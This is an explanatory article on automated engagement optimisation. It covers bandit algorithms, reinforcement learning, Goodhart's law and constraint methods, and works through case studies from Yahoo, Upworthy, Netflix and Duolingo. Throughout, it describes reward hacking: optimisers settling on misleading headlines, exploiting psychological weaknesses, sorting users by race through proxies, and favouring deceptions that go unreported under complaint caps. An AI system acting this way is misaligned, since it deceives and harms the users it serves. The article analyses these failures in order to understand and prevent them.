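# Automated search for what engages users, and the harmful proxies it finds

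## What the optimiser searches over and what it is told to maximise

Automated engagement optimisation uses software to test changes to an online product on its users. The software may vary an article's headline, a video's picture, the timing of a reminder or the wording of a chatbot's reply. It records how users respond and, over many repetitions, shifts towards the versions that increase a chosen measure of engagement, such as clicks, viewing time, replies, reactions or return visits.

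An automated search for what engages users can settle on a version that succeeds because it misleads people, upsets them or sorts them by ethnicity, though nobody who built the system asked for that. How this happens depends on what the software is allowed to change and which number it has to increase.

### Signifiers

The design writer Don Norman, in his 2008 ACM Interactions column *Signifiers, not affordances*, used the word "signifier" for any perceivable cue that people can read as a sign of something, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a traveller rushing to catch a train takes a crowd on the platform as a sign that the train has not come yet, and an empty platform as a sign that it has gone. The crowd is not a deliberate signal, and at a busy station it may be waiting for a different train. On a website, signifiers include a word in a headline, a face in a thumbnail (the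 small preview picture of a video) or a red badge on an icon. Norman points out that it makes no difference to the person reading a cue whether it was deliberate. A red badge that software found by trial and error can therefore draw people back to an app as well as one a psychologist designed.

A learned signifier is a signifier that a system has found, from data about behaviour, to affect the metric it maximises, whether or not anyone has named it. The system may record only that version 14 gets more clicks than version 9, without describing the difference that matters to readers, such as a hint that a celebrity has died.

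### From A/B tests to reinforcement learning

An A/B test assigns users at random to two or more versions and compares the results. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains that random assignment balances other influences between the groups, so that apart from chance, only the change being tested can account for a difference. *SEAByTE* (2022), which presents a system for automating such tests, lists among the prerequisites that the key metrics are agreed and can be evaluated in practice. Something that is hard to measure, such as whether readers feel deceived, can easily be left out before the experiment starts.

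A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, observes a reward, and adjusts its next pick without waiting for the end of a test. The reward is the number engineers build the system to increase. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the running example of a news site that picks a headline for each new visitor, where the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. Because the algorithm learns the reward only of the arm it picked, it must try arms that look worse in some rounds (exploration) and pick the best arm so far in the rest (exploitation). One common rule takes each arm's average reward, adds a bonus that shrinks as the arm is tried more often, and picks the arm with the highest total.

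A contextual bandit receives features of the user and the content before it picks an arm. Slivkins gives the user's location and demographics as examples. An arm that does well with some users may do badly with others, so the algorithm looks for a good policy (a rule for what to show to whom) instead of one best arm.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and reward, and many practitioners count contextual bandits as a simple case of it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) illustrates full RL with an imaginary video app in which the policy picks the next video based on everything the user has watched and skipped, and the reward is watch-time. The algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, usually written r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It therefore takes into account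 that today's video changes what the user will watch tomorrow, whereas a contextual bandit treats each visit as a fresh draw that its earlier choices did not influence.

Any of these searches is unsupervised, as the term is used here, if its findings reach users without a person approving each one. This differs from "unsupervised learning" in machine learning, which means summarising data without labels, for instance by grouping the videos a person has watched into clusters.

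### Three headlines

Suppose that a news site has one article and three possible headlines for it. All the figures are invented.

| Headline | Viewers who click | Clickers who feel misled | Misled readers per 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 4% | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| B, vivid | 5% | 4% | 0.2 |
| C, misleading | 7% | 20% | 1.4 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. *LOLA* (2024), a bandit framework for content experiments, has an ordinary setting in which the arms are different headlines for the same article.

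After 1,000 views of each headline, the expected tallies are 40, 50 and 70 clicks. A bandit rewarded for clicks moves its traffic to C and, apart from occasional exploration, keeps it there. Over a million views, C misleads about 14,000 readers, whereas A would have misled 1,000. The system stores only an average and a count for each headline, so it settles on a deceptive one without having any variable for truth or for what a headline promises.

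In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. It has intent, as they use the word, only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves its objective. The headline bandit has the incentive but not the intent. They add that the lack of intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

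Clicks are a reasonable proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for something else, here a reader's interest, but they work well only up to a point. Suppose the editors define a headline's value as the number of readers who got what it promised minus the number who were misled. Headline A then scores 3.9 − 0.1 = 3.8 per 100 views, B scores 4.6 and C scores 4.2. Clicks rise from A to B and again from B to C, but value rises from A to B and then falls from B to C.

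Headline C would still be the best if the penalty for misleading a reader were less than two-thirds of the credit for satisfying one. Somebody has to set that penalty, and using clicks alone as the reward is already a choice, because it counts a misled reader as a success. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system raises its reward in a way that defeats the purpose for which people chose that reward. When raising the reward also hurts or wrongs users, the cue or quantity behind the increase is a harmful proxy.

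### How a found cue does harm

Headline C gets more clicks by giving readers a false belief about the article. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) cites a case from the 2016 United States presidential election, in which a group of companies seeking advertising revenue found by trial and error that targeted fake political stories were extremely effective at drawing clicks, and produced as many as they could. People ran that search, but Albanie and colleagues argue that even a fairly simple algorithm with the same objective could have found the same strategy. This is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it.

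A cue can also be true and still work by exploiting a weakness. Early experiments in psychology found that unpredictable rewards were the most effective way to steer an animal's behaviour, and casinos apply the idea when they give a losing gambler a surprise prize. A feed that occasionally shows something delightful could hold people in the same way. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that nudges people into a long video series, which they then finish because of the hours they have already put in. Checking content for accuracy would not catch either the feed or the recommender. It is also hard to separate harmful uses of a weakness from acceptable ones, because some do good. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely because people leave defaults alone.

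In other cases the cue stands in for a protected trait, such as ethnicity or religion, on the basis of which it may be unlawful or unjust to treat people differently. For example, a contextual bandit might receive each user's viewing history but no information about ethnicity. If members of one community tend to watch the same channels, a policy that sorts people by channel also sorts them, roughly, by ethnicity. Deleting an ethnicity field would not prevent this, because the viewing history carries much of the same information. Every item shown may be honest, so any wrong lies in who is shown what. The same kind of sorting can serve viewers by recommending films in their own language, or harm them by steering one group towards more expensive loans.

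### The search widens

Choosing an item is the narrowest task. In the headline example, editors wrote all the headlines, so the optimiser could pick nothing worse than the worst one they had written. Most of the bandits that companies ran on headlines, pictures and reminders in the 2010s were of this kind.

A system that chooses a sequence of items can show a dull one now because it makes a later one more effective. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could do so gradually. Gilbert and colleagues regard contextual bandits as less worrying than full RL because, although reward hacking remains possible, the algorithm cannot plan a manipulation over a longer period.

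Once a language model writes the content, the optimiser no longer chooses from a fixed list of arms. The system can produce a thousand headlines for one article, and a person may never have read the one that wins.

The widest task is objective search, in which software also varies what the system should maximise. It can change which signals count, how they are weighted, or the code that computes the reward. For example, it might compare a reward of clicks alone with one that adds 0.3 for each return visit within a week. Judging which objective did better requires a further measure, so the problem of picking a trustworthy measure remains.

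### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated about monetary policy in 1975, is now usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, taken from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The simplest is that proxy and goal never correlate perfectly, so a basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets tall players who are not always good. In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes into a range where the correlation seen in ordinary cases no longer holds, so the most clickable headline anyone could write is probably a lie even though most vivid headlines may well be good ones.

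A proxy can also become less reliable when people react to its use. Gilbert and colleagues describe a recommender trained when a celebrity's face in a thumbnail predicted clicks well. Once the recommender favours such faces, makers of poor videos add them to their thumbnails, and the prediction gets worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show why the strength of the search matters. They model a content platform whose total value is the sum of four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of these four quantities at 100. The designers reward only the first two, because well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure.

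Some illustrative numbers, not taken from the paper, show the effect. The platform starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, where total value is 16. Only the first two numbers are rewarded, so the reward is 2. Optimisation moves the platform to 5, 5, 5 and 5, where total value is 20 and the reward is 10. The reward can still rise, so the process continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. Total value and the reward are now both 14.1, which leaves total value lower than at the start.

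Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, everything the reward leaves out ends at its minimum. If a neglected quantity were still above its minimum, the system could lower it, use the freed resource to raise a rewarded quantity, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet. The proof assumes that all the valued things compete for shared resources and that optimisation runs to the end. A system that writes its own candidates and tests thousands of them gets closer to that end point than one that chooses among three headlines, which comes nowhere near it.

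Optimising a proxy does not always harm the goal, however. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap between the two, and study G among cases where M exceeds a rising threshold m. If G and ξ are independent, both follow bell curves, and G varies more than ξ, the expected goal rises with m at a rate of Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)). With variances of 4 and 1, the expected goal rises by 0.8 for each unit increase in m. In this case, which they call benign, the proxy becomes useless for telling the very best cases apart, but selecting on it still raises the expected goal.

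Majka and El-Mhamdi also work out a case where the result reverses. Here the gap is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are far more common than on a bell curve, and it tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selecting harder on the proxy then drives the goal towards its minimum. A few headlines that draw enormous numbers of clicks because they are false would produce this kind of pattern. Which case applies to a real engagement metric has to be measured, and they concede that in practice nobody has direct access to either the goal or the gap. The news site in the example logs clicks, but unless it also asks readers whether they felt misled, headline C will look like a success.

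## 2010 to 2020: bandits choose among headlines, pictures and reminders written by people

An editor who read headline C before publication would probably have cut it. Companies that ran bandits in the 2010s relied on this kind of check. Editors at Yahoo chose which articles could appear on the front page, artists and designers at Netflix made the pictures that advertise each film, and staff at Duolingo, a language-learning app, wrote the reminders to practise. The software only chose among these options. If every option is acceptable, it seems that no choice among them can do much harm. Companies mostly left this assumption unstated, though Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues came close to stating it in *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, where they wrote that each picture should be engaging, informative and representative of the title, to avoid "clickbait".

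### LinUCB at Yahoo

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) presented LinUCB, a contextual bandit designed for the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. The panel gave one article a large picture and a summary. LinUCB's task was to choose that article for each visitor from a small pool that editors refreshed every hour. The reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

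The researchers started from more than a thousand possible facts about each user, including gender, age band, location and past activity on Yahoo's sites. They estimated which kinds of article each user liked, then used a clustering procedure to form five groups of users with similar tastes. The groups had no names, and the method does not require names. A visitor's feature vector x consists of six numbers: the degree to which the visitor belongs to each of the five groups, and a constant 1.

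LinUCB treats the chance of a click as linear in these features. Each article a has its own weights θₐ, and the expected reward, xᵀθₐ, is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. For example, if an article has a weight of 0.10 for one group and 0.02 for another, a visitor who belongs 75% to the first and 25% to the second has an expected click rate of 0.075 + 0.005 = 0.08, ignoring the constant.

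Nobody knows the true weights, so the algorithm estimates them from past clicks by ridge regression, a form of least-squares fitting that pulls the weights towards zero when data are scarce. It keeps a matrix Aₐ, which starts as the identity matrix and grows by xxᵀ each time a visitor sees article a, and a vector bₐ, which starts at zero and grows by x each time a visitor clicks on it. The estimate is θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ. For each visitor, LinUCB picks the article with the highest value of

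xᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The part before the plus sign is the estimated click rate. The part after it is the confidence bonus, which is large when few similar visitors have seen the article and shrinks as more do. A larger α gives this uncertainty more weight. Li and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) makes the bonus wide enough to cover the true click rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, α is about 2.4. They note that such values may be larger than necessary, and they tuned α on one day of data.

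The algebra is simple if there are only two groups, every visitor belongs wholly to one of them, and there is no constant. If n visitors from a group have seen an article and k of them clicked, the estimate is k/(n + 1) and the bonus is α/√(n + 1). Suppose α is 0.5 and the pool holds an article on football and one on pensions. In group 1, the football article has 5 clicks from 15 views and the pensions article has 1 from 3. In group 2, the football article has 1 click from 8 views and the pensions article has 3 from 8. These figures are invented, and real click rates are much lower.

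| Round | Visitor | Football: estimate + bonus | Pensions: estimate + bonus | Choice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group 1 | 0.313 + 0.125 = 0.438 | 0.250 + 0.250 = 0.500 | Pensions | No click |
| 2 | Group 1 | 0.313 + 0.125 = 0.438 | 0.200 + 0.224 = 0.424 | Football | Click |
| 3 | Group 2 | 0.111 + 0.167 = 0.278 | 0.333 + 0.167 = 0.500 | Pensions | Click |

In round 1 the pensions article wins despite its lower estimate, because only three visitors from group 1 have seen it, which makes its bonus larger. After the visitor sees the article and does not click, its estimate and bonus both fall, and football wins round 2. In round 3 the visitor comes from the group that has clicked more on pensions. If these patterns hold, the two groups will soon see different front pages, though no editor chose this.

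Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on recorded traffic from May 2009, when Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visitors. They went through a week of these records, about 36 million, and kept only those where LinUCB chose the article the visitor had actually seen. Because the original choice was random, the remaining records give an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's performance, provided that visits are independent of one another. The baseline was ε-greedy without user features, a simple bandit that shows a random article in a small share of views, ε, and the best article so far in the rest. LinUCB drew an estimated 12.5% more clicks than this baseline, though a live test might have given a different figure.

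Most of the gain came from the user features. With the same features, ε-greedy gained 10.8%, while a confidence bonus without features gained nothing once the system was serving its best guesses. In the most extreme case, personalising who saw an article raised its click rate from 1.31 to 3.03 times the average under random choice.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, explores by drawing at random instead of adding a bonus. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each arm's click rate, wide for an arm with few views and narrow for one with many. For each visitor it draws one value from every distribution, shows the arm with the highest value, and updates that arm's distribution after the response. It will sometimes draw a high value for an arm with one click from three views, and show it again. If the next several hundred views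 bring no clicks, it will hardly ever show that arm again. The chance that the algorithm shows an arm therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that the arm is the best one.

### What clicks select for at Upworthy

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became known for clickbait, used A/B tests instead of bandits. Its editors wrote every headline. They commonly had to propose 25 for a story, and the most promising ones went into a randomised test to see which got the most clicks. The records of these tests are therefore a large sample of what selection by clicks favours.

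In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) started with 22,743 tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. They kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines, which covered 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. A typical test compared four headlines for one story. The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and estimated their effect on clicks within each test, adjusting for the headline's length, its complexity and the age of the site. They fixed their hypotheses and methods before receiving the main data.

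In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would take the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 views. Readers clicked more on headlines with negative words even though Upworthy marketed itself as a positive news outlet and its writers used slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83% of all words against 2.62%).

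An editor could hardly have noticed the preference for negative words from a single test, because it becomes visible only across thousands of them. On average, each headline in the analysed tests had about 3,800 views. At a click rate of 1.39%, that makes 53 clicks. One more negative word would make it 54, but chance alone commonly moves such a count by about seven in either direction. Differences between whole headlines could be far larger. In one test, a headline about being raped at work and silenced by your boss had a click rate of 0.92%, while one about giving twelve minutes to support the troops had 0.21%.

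Negative emotions differed in their effect on clicks. Words expressing sadness raised clicks and words expressing joy lowered them, as Robertson and colleagues had predicted. Contrary to their prediction, words expressing fear lowered clicks. The result for anger was inconclusive, although an exploratory analysis found that outrage and disapproval were associated with higher click rates. They suggest that fear and anger may matter more for what people share in public than for what they read in private.

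Readers were randomly assigned whole headlines, so a headline containing the word "awful" may also have differed from its rivals in ways that the adjustments missed. The archive holds only totals for each headline, so it cannot show whether anyone felt worse after reading, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about readers' feelings. They also did not measure whether the negative headlines were less accurate. The calculation seems sound. According to *Headlines with a negative twist boost the consumption of online news* (2023), two teams separately submitted papers on the same data in the same week, with almost identical results, before they joined forces. Both teams used Upworthy's records, so their agreement does not show that other sites' readers behave in the same way.

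### Netflix personalises its artwork

Netflix tested pictures on its members before it began to personalise them. Engadget's *Netflix knows which video thumbnails you're likely to click* (2016) lists some of the company's findings. Members were more likely to click on pictures with faces, and fewer faces worked better. Villains worked well for action films and children's shows. These are learned signifiers that someone had noticed and named. Netflix also used a bandit without context to find the one picture per title that led the largest share of all members to press play.

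In December 2017 Chandrashekar and colleagues, engineers at Netflix, described the replacement, a contextual bandit that picks a picture for each member. Designers supply up to a few dozen pictures per title. The system shows some of them at random and records which picture each member saw for each title and whether the member played the title. A model trained on these records predicts how likely a member is to play the title after seeing each picture, and Netflix shows the picture with the highest prediction. The engineers named LinUCB and Thompson sampling among the suitable methods. They said the model's inputs could include the titles a member has played and their genres, the member's country, language preferences and device, and the time and day.

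In Netflix's examples, a member who has watched many romantic films might see Matt Damon and Minnie Driver on the picture for *Good Will Hunting*, while a member who prefers comedies might see Robin Williams. For *Pulp Fiction*, someone who has watched many films with Uma Thurman might see her, and a fan of John Travolta might see him. Netflix used data to determine which signals mattered, rather than writing such rules by hand.

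The engineers also tried to keep the bandit from favouring misleading pictures. A picture can persuade people to start a film that they soon abandon, so the reward depended on the quality of engagement as well as whether the member pressed play. The engineers reported a significant lift in the company's core metrics in an A/B test against the unpersonalised bandit, but published no figures. The improvement was larger for titles that a member had not interacted with before, presumably because the picture matters more when the title is unfamiliar. Netflix then introduced personalised artwork for all its members.

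### The complaints of October 2018

On 18 October 2018 Stacia L. Brown, creator of the podcast *Hope Chest*, asked on Twitter whether other people's Netflix queues also showed them posters featuring Black cast members to get them to watch. Her example was *Like Father*, a film with two white stars, Kelsey Grammer and Kristen Bell. According to TechCentral's *Netflix denies tailoring movie artwork based on race* (2018), several Black subscribers pointed to a picture for the film that featured Leonard Ouzts and Blaire Brooks, two Black actors with small parts. Brown estimated that they had at most ten minutes on screen and 20 lines between them.

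White users replied to Brown with the pictures they had received for some of the same titles, and Colorlines' *Is Netflix Misleading You Based on Your Race?* reproduced several of their posts. The podcast host Tolani Shoneye told The Guardian, in an interview quoted by Highsnobiety, that she had watched 30 minutes of a romantic comedy because she thought it was about the Black couple on its poster. She also said Netflix kept presenting a Zac Efron film she had already seen as a Michael B. Jordan film. Tim Harrington, a broadcasting analyst, told The Independent that some users had received artwork with Black actors for *Lewis*, a British series with two white leads and an almost entirely white cast.

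Netflix denied using demographics to personalise artwork. The Fader's *Netflix users suggest the service is targeting black viewers with inaccurate movie* (2018) printed a statement in which the company said that it did not ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity and so could not use this information. "The only information we use is a member's viewing history," it said. A year earlier, its engineers had listed more possible inputs, though Netflix may not have used all of them.

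### How a viewing history could stand in for race

The denial and the complaint can both be correct, because the denial is about what goes into the system and the complaint is about who gets which picture. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a service has 10,000 members, of whom 2,000 are Black, and does not record anyone's race. It has two pictures for a film, one showing the white leads and the other showing two Black supporting actors. The system has grouped members by their viewing histories, and members of group 1 watch many films with Black leads. Of the Black members, 60% are in group 1, compared with 10% of everyone else. For a trial period, the system shows the pictures at random and records how often each one leads to a play.

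| Group by viewing history | Black members | Other members | Plays with leads' picture | Plays with supporting actors' picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1,200 | 800 | 4% | 6% |
| Group 2 | 800 | 7,200 | 5% | 3% |

The system then shows each group the picture with the higher play rate in that group, as its engineers intended. Group 1 sees the supporting actors and produces 120 plays (6% of 2,000). Group 2 sees the leads and produces 400 (5% of 8,000). The total is 520, compared with 480 if everyone had seen the leads. The supporting actors are shown to 60% of Black members and 10% of other members, although race was never an input and the system identifies group 1 only by a number.

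The policy sorts members by race only because viewing history is linked to race. If 20% of Black members and 20% of everyone else were in group 1, the same policy would sort members by taste alone, and both populations would see the same mix of pictures. Whether Netflix's system sorted its real members by race therefore depends on how strong the link was among them, which the public accounts do not show.

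It is well established that Netflix chose pictures with a contextual bandit, that the bandit used viewing history, and that Netflix's engineers expected members to respond to actors they had watched before. Some Black members also received pictures of minor Black characters. The claim that they received them more often than white members did is an inference from scattered posts, and people who received unremarkable pictures had little reason to post them. Chance may explain some cases. Slides from a 2018 Netflix talk at QCon, a software conference, include an ε-greedy example, in which the bandit makes a fixed share of its choices at random. According to TechCentral, Netflix also often shows viewers a different picture for the same show if earlier ones did not persuade them to watch it.

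The inference is still plausible because it needs no mechanism beyond the one the engineers described. A system that can learn to show Uma Thurman to people who watch her films can also learn to show Black supporting actors to people who watch films with Black casts. Confirming the inference would take a controlled comparison, like those researchers later ran to detect discrimination in ad delivery.

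The safeguard against clickbait might not have stopped such pictures. Shoneye watched for half an hour. If the measure of quality depends largely on viewing time, that half hour counts the same whether a viewer is enjoying the film or waiting for the couple on the poster to appear.

### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo sends learners a daily reminder to practise, and used to pick it at random from a pool of pre-written templates. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes replacing the random choice with a bandit whose reward was a completed lesson. "Sleeping" and "recovering" refer to complications that ordinary bandit algorithms don't handle.

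An arm is "sleeping" when the system may not use it. For example, some templates make sense only on Mondays, or only for learners who have bet on keeping up a streak of daily practice. This makes raw success rates misleading, because learners with long streaks tend to complete a lesson whatever the message. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* therefore compares each template only with others sent to the same type of learner. If 60% of learners complete a lesson after a streak message, and 58% of similar learners do so after other messages, the system credits the streak message with two percentage points, not 60.

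An arm is "recovering" when its effect drops after use and returns with time. Duolingo's engineers analysed about 200 million reminders and confirmed that a message works better when the learner has not seen it before. An ordinary bandit would find the best template and send it every day. Duolingo's version lowers a template's score after each use, and the penalty fades along a forgetting curve, which the company also uses to model how people forget words. In an invented example, a template has a score of 5 and a penalty that starts at 4 and halves every ten days. Right after use the template scores 1, so a fresh template with a score of 3 beats it. After 20 days the penalty has shrunk to 1 and the template scores 4, so it wins again.

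In a live experiment, the bandit increased daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. The control group received templates chosen at random from a pool that Duolingo had already improved through years of A/B tests, so Yancey and Settles consider the comparison demanding.

In its public account, Duolingo names only one template that did well, "Time for [language]". It worked very well for people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English. The account does not show whether friendly, neutral or reproachful messages did best overall. Duolingo says that most people have probably swiped a reminder away and felt a bit guilty, and in *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, a machine-learning engineer, vicki, describes one reminder that produced guilt every time it arrived. But the published evidence does not show that the bandit learned to favor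 reminders that cause guilt.

vicki nevertheless defends the system, on the ground that the company's goal matches the learner's: anyone who stops practising forgets the language. This is a reasonable argument for using completed lessons as the reward, since they are closer to what learners want than opened notifications would be. It does not settle how the reminders obtain those lessons. The data that Duolingo released for other researchers record which template each learner received and whether the learner responded within two hours. On that measure, a lesson completed out of guilt and one completed out of interest count the same.

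### Approving the arms and approving the policy

People reviewed the arms, which limited what these systems could do. On Yahoo's front page, LinUCB could only show articles that editors had chosen. Duolingo's bandit could not write a threat because it only chose among reminders written by people. This protection weakened later, when language models trained on users' reactions began to write the content.

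However, the reviewers did not approve the policy that assigned arms to people. Suppose designers approve 20 pictures for a film and the system sorts members into five groups. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways to assign one picture to each group. Approving the pictures rules out none of these assignments, including any that show a film's minor Black characters mainly to Black viewers. A picture of two supporting actors may be fair as one of 20, but each member sees only one picture at a time and may take it as a sign of who the film is about.

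The number of possible picture assignments grows further with each title on the page. Chandrashekar and colleagues described a simplified approach that ranks the pictures for each title separately. A member's home page could then show pictures of Black actors for one film after another with white leads, without anyone having checked the whole page first.

Reviewing a policy means checking who receives what, and repeating the check as new clicks change the assignments. Checking for differences by race requires data on members' race, or at least an estimate of it. Netflix said it did not ask for such data, which kept race out of the inputs but also left the company without a direct way to find out whether it was showing different pictures to members of different races.

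## 2013 to 2026: constraints and guardrail metrics

A bandit may change its policy after every click, far too often for anyone to review by hand. Engineers can instead write a limit into the optimisation so that the system avoids policies whose measured harm is too high. Similarly, companies that run A/B tests check at the end of each test whether the new version has worsened any of a list of other measures. In both cases, somebody has to decide beforehand which harms to measure.

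### A limit on expected harm

Constrained optimisation looks for the policy π that solves

maximise R(π) subject to H(π) ≤ c

Here R(π) is the expected reward, H(π) is the expected harm, and c is a limit that people choose. The standard method combines the two in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(H(π) − c), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ sets how much reward L subtracts for each unit of harm. An algorithm can find the right λ by trial and error. It picks the policy with the highest L at the current λ, raises λ if that policy exceeds the limit, and lowers λ towards zero if the policy stays below it. If the policy with the most reward is already within the limit, λ ends at zero and the constraint has no effect, in which case engineers say it does not bind.

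Per 100 views, headline A from the earlier example draws 4 clicks and misleads 0.1 readers, B draws 5 and misleads 0.2, and C draws 7 and misleads 1.4. Suppose the editors cap the average at 0.5 misled readers per 100 views. With a penalty of λ clicks per misled reader, B scores 5 − 0.2λ and C scores 7 − 1.4λ. These scores are equal when λ is 5/3, where A is well behind. With a smaller penalty, C gets all the traffic and exceeds the cap. With a larger one, B gets it all, or A does once λ passes 10, and part of the cap goes unused. The best policy therefore splits the traffic between B and C. If q is the share of views that go to C, then 0.2(1 − q) + 1.4q = 0.5, which gives q = 0.25.

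| Rule | Headlines shown | Clicks per 100 views | Misled readers per 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | C | 7 | 1.4 |
| At most 0.5 misled readers, on average | 75% B, 25% C | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| At most 0.5 misled readers, for each headline | B | 5 | 0.2 |
| At most 0.5 complaints, on average | C | 7 | 1.4 |

The optimiser still shows the misleading headline, C, under the average cap. Over a million views, C appears 250,000 times and accounts for 3,500 of the 5,000 misled readers. The cap works as a total allowance, and the optimiser uses all of it because misleading more readers also brings more clicks. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins introduced an early bandit method with a total allowance, "bandits with knapsacks", in 2013. Each choice uses up part of a fixed stock, and the method does not restrict what the algorithm does in any single round.

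A cap on each headline removes C and lowers clicks by 0.5 per 100 views. This rule is better if nobody should see a headline like C, and editors could apply it by deleting C from the list.

Both caps require the site to know how many readers each headline misled. Suppose it counts complaints instead, and one misled reader in ten complains. C then produces 0.14 complaints per 100 views, far below 0.5, so neither cap has an effect and C gets all the traffic. Editors who knew that only one misled reader in ten complains could lower the average cap to 0.05 complaints per 100 views, which would restore the mix of 75% B and 25% C.

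Even this correction fails if the complaint rate varies between headlines. Suppose headline D draws as many clicks as C and misleads as many readers, but subtly enough that only one in 50 complains. It produces 0.028 complaints per 100 views and would receive all the traffic under the stricter cap. With thousands of candidates, an optimiser is likely to find headlines like D, because a cap on complaints favours deceptions readers do not notice.

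### Who bears the permitted harm

A cap on the average does not restrict which readers the system may mislead. When the bandit mixes B and C at random, every reader runs the same risk. A contextual bandit can get more clicks by showing C mostly to the people who respond to it most.

Suppose that a quarter of readers click on C 9% of the time and the rest about 6.3%, for an average of 7%. B's click rate is 5% in both groups, and C misleads 1.4 readers per 100 views in both. For every 100 views, switching from B to C misleads 1.2 more readers in either group, but it adds 4 clicks in the first group and only 1.3 in the second. The best policy under the cap shows C to the first group on every visit and B to everyone else. The click rate rises from 5.5% to 6%, and the average harm stays at 0.5 misled readers per 100 views. However, readers in the first group are now seven times as likely as the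 others to be misled on each view.

A separate limit for each group prevents this, but only for groups that someone has defined. If the limit counts complaints, the system can also gain by showing C to people who rarely complain, and they may be the people least able to protect themselves.

### A floor under revenue

Some constraints protect the company instead of its users. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a firm called Zonlex whose manager would like to run a bandit on its landing page. Ordinary bandits experiment widely at first, and Zonlex cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. The constraint is

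μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(Iₜ) ≥ (1 − α)μ₀t for every round t

where μ(Iₛ) is the expected reward of the arm shown in round s, μ₀ is that of the default arm, and α is the fraction the firm can afford to lose, here 0.1.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the arm that an ordinary bandit with a confidence bonus would show in each round. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of what the total reward would be through the current round if it showed that arm. If the estimate meets the floor, it shows the arm, and otherwise it shows the default. For example, with headline A as the default, the floor is 3.6 clicks per 100 views, and every 100 views of A add a surplus of 0.4 clicks. The pessimistic estimate for an untried headline is zero, so the algorithm has to show A nine times before it can show B or C once.

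Wu and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can set close to 1, the total stays above the floor in every round. This guarantee increases regret, the reward lost compared with always showing the best arm. Conservative UCB adds a term to the regret that grows only slowly with the number of rounds, while a cruder method that shows the default until it has built up enough surplus multiplies the regret. Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated data. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to bandits that see user features, with the company's existing policy as the baseline.

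A revenue floor doesn't help keep headline C out. C gets 7 clicks per 100 views and the floor is 3.6, so showing C makes the constraint easier to meet. The same mathematics could keep readers' satisfaction above a floor, but the site would have to measure satisfaction.

### Limits learned from examples

Parents may find it easier to point at films their children should not see than to write down a rule. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, designed a bandit that learns constraints from examples. In a training phase, the system makes choices and a teacher marks each one as allowed or not. Once live, it observes rewards but receives no further feedback on violations. It scores each option by a weighted combination of what it has learned from rewards and from the teacher. The designer sets the weight, from 0 (follow only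 the teacher) to 1 (follow only the reward).

The researchers tested this on film ratings. The data contained no constraints, so they made up a table of which genres were unsuitable for which age bands and assigned ages to users at random. After 100,000 training examples, the system made 50,000 recommendations. It broke the rules about 27,700 times with a weight of 1, about 2,400 times with 0.75, about 210 times with 0.5 and never with 0.25. At 0.25 it also earned slightly more reward than a bandit that was given the rules as a list. After only 5,000 training examples, however, a weight of 0.25 led to about 260 violations. The weight only balances two scores, so a large enough reward can always outweigh a low score from the teacher.

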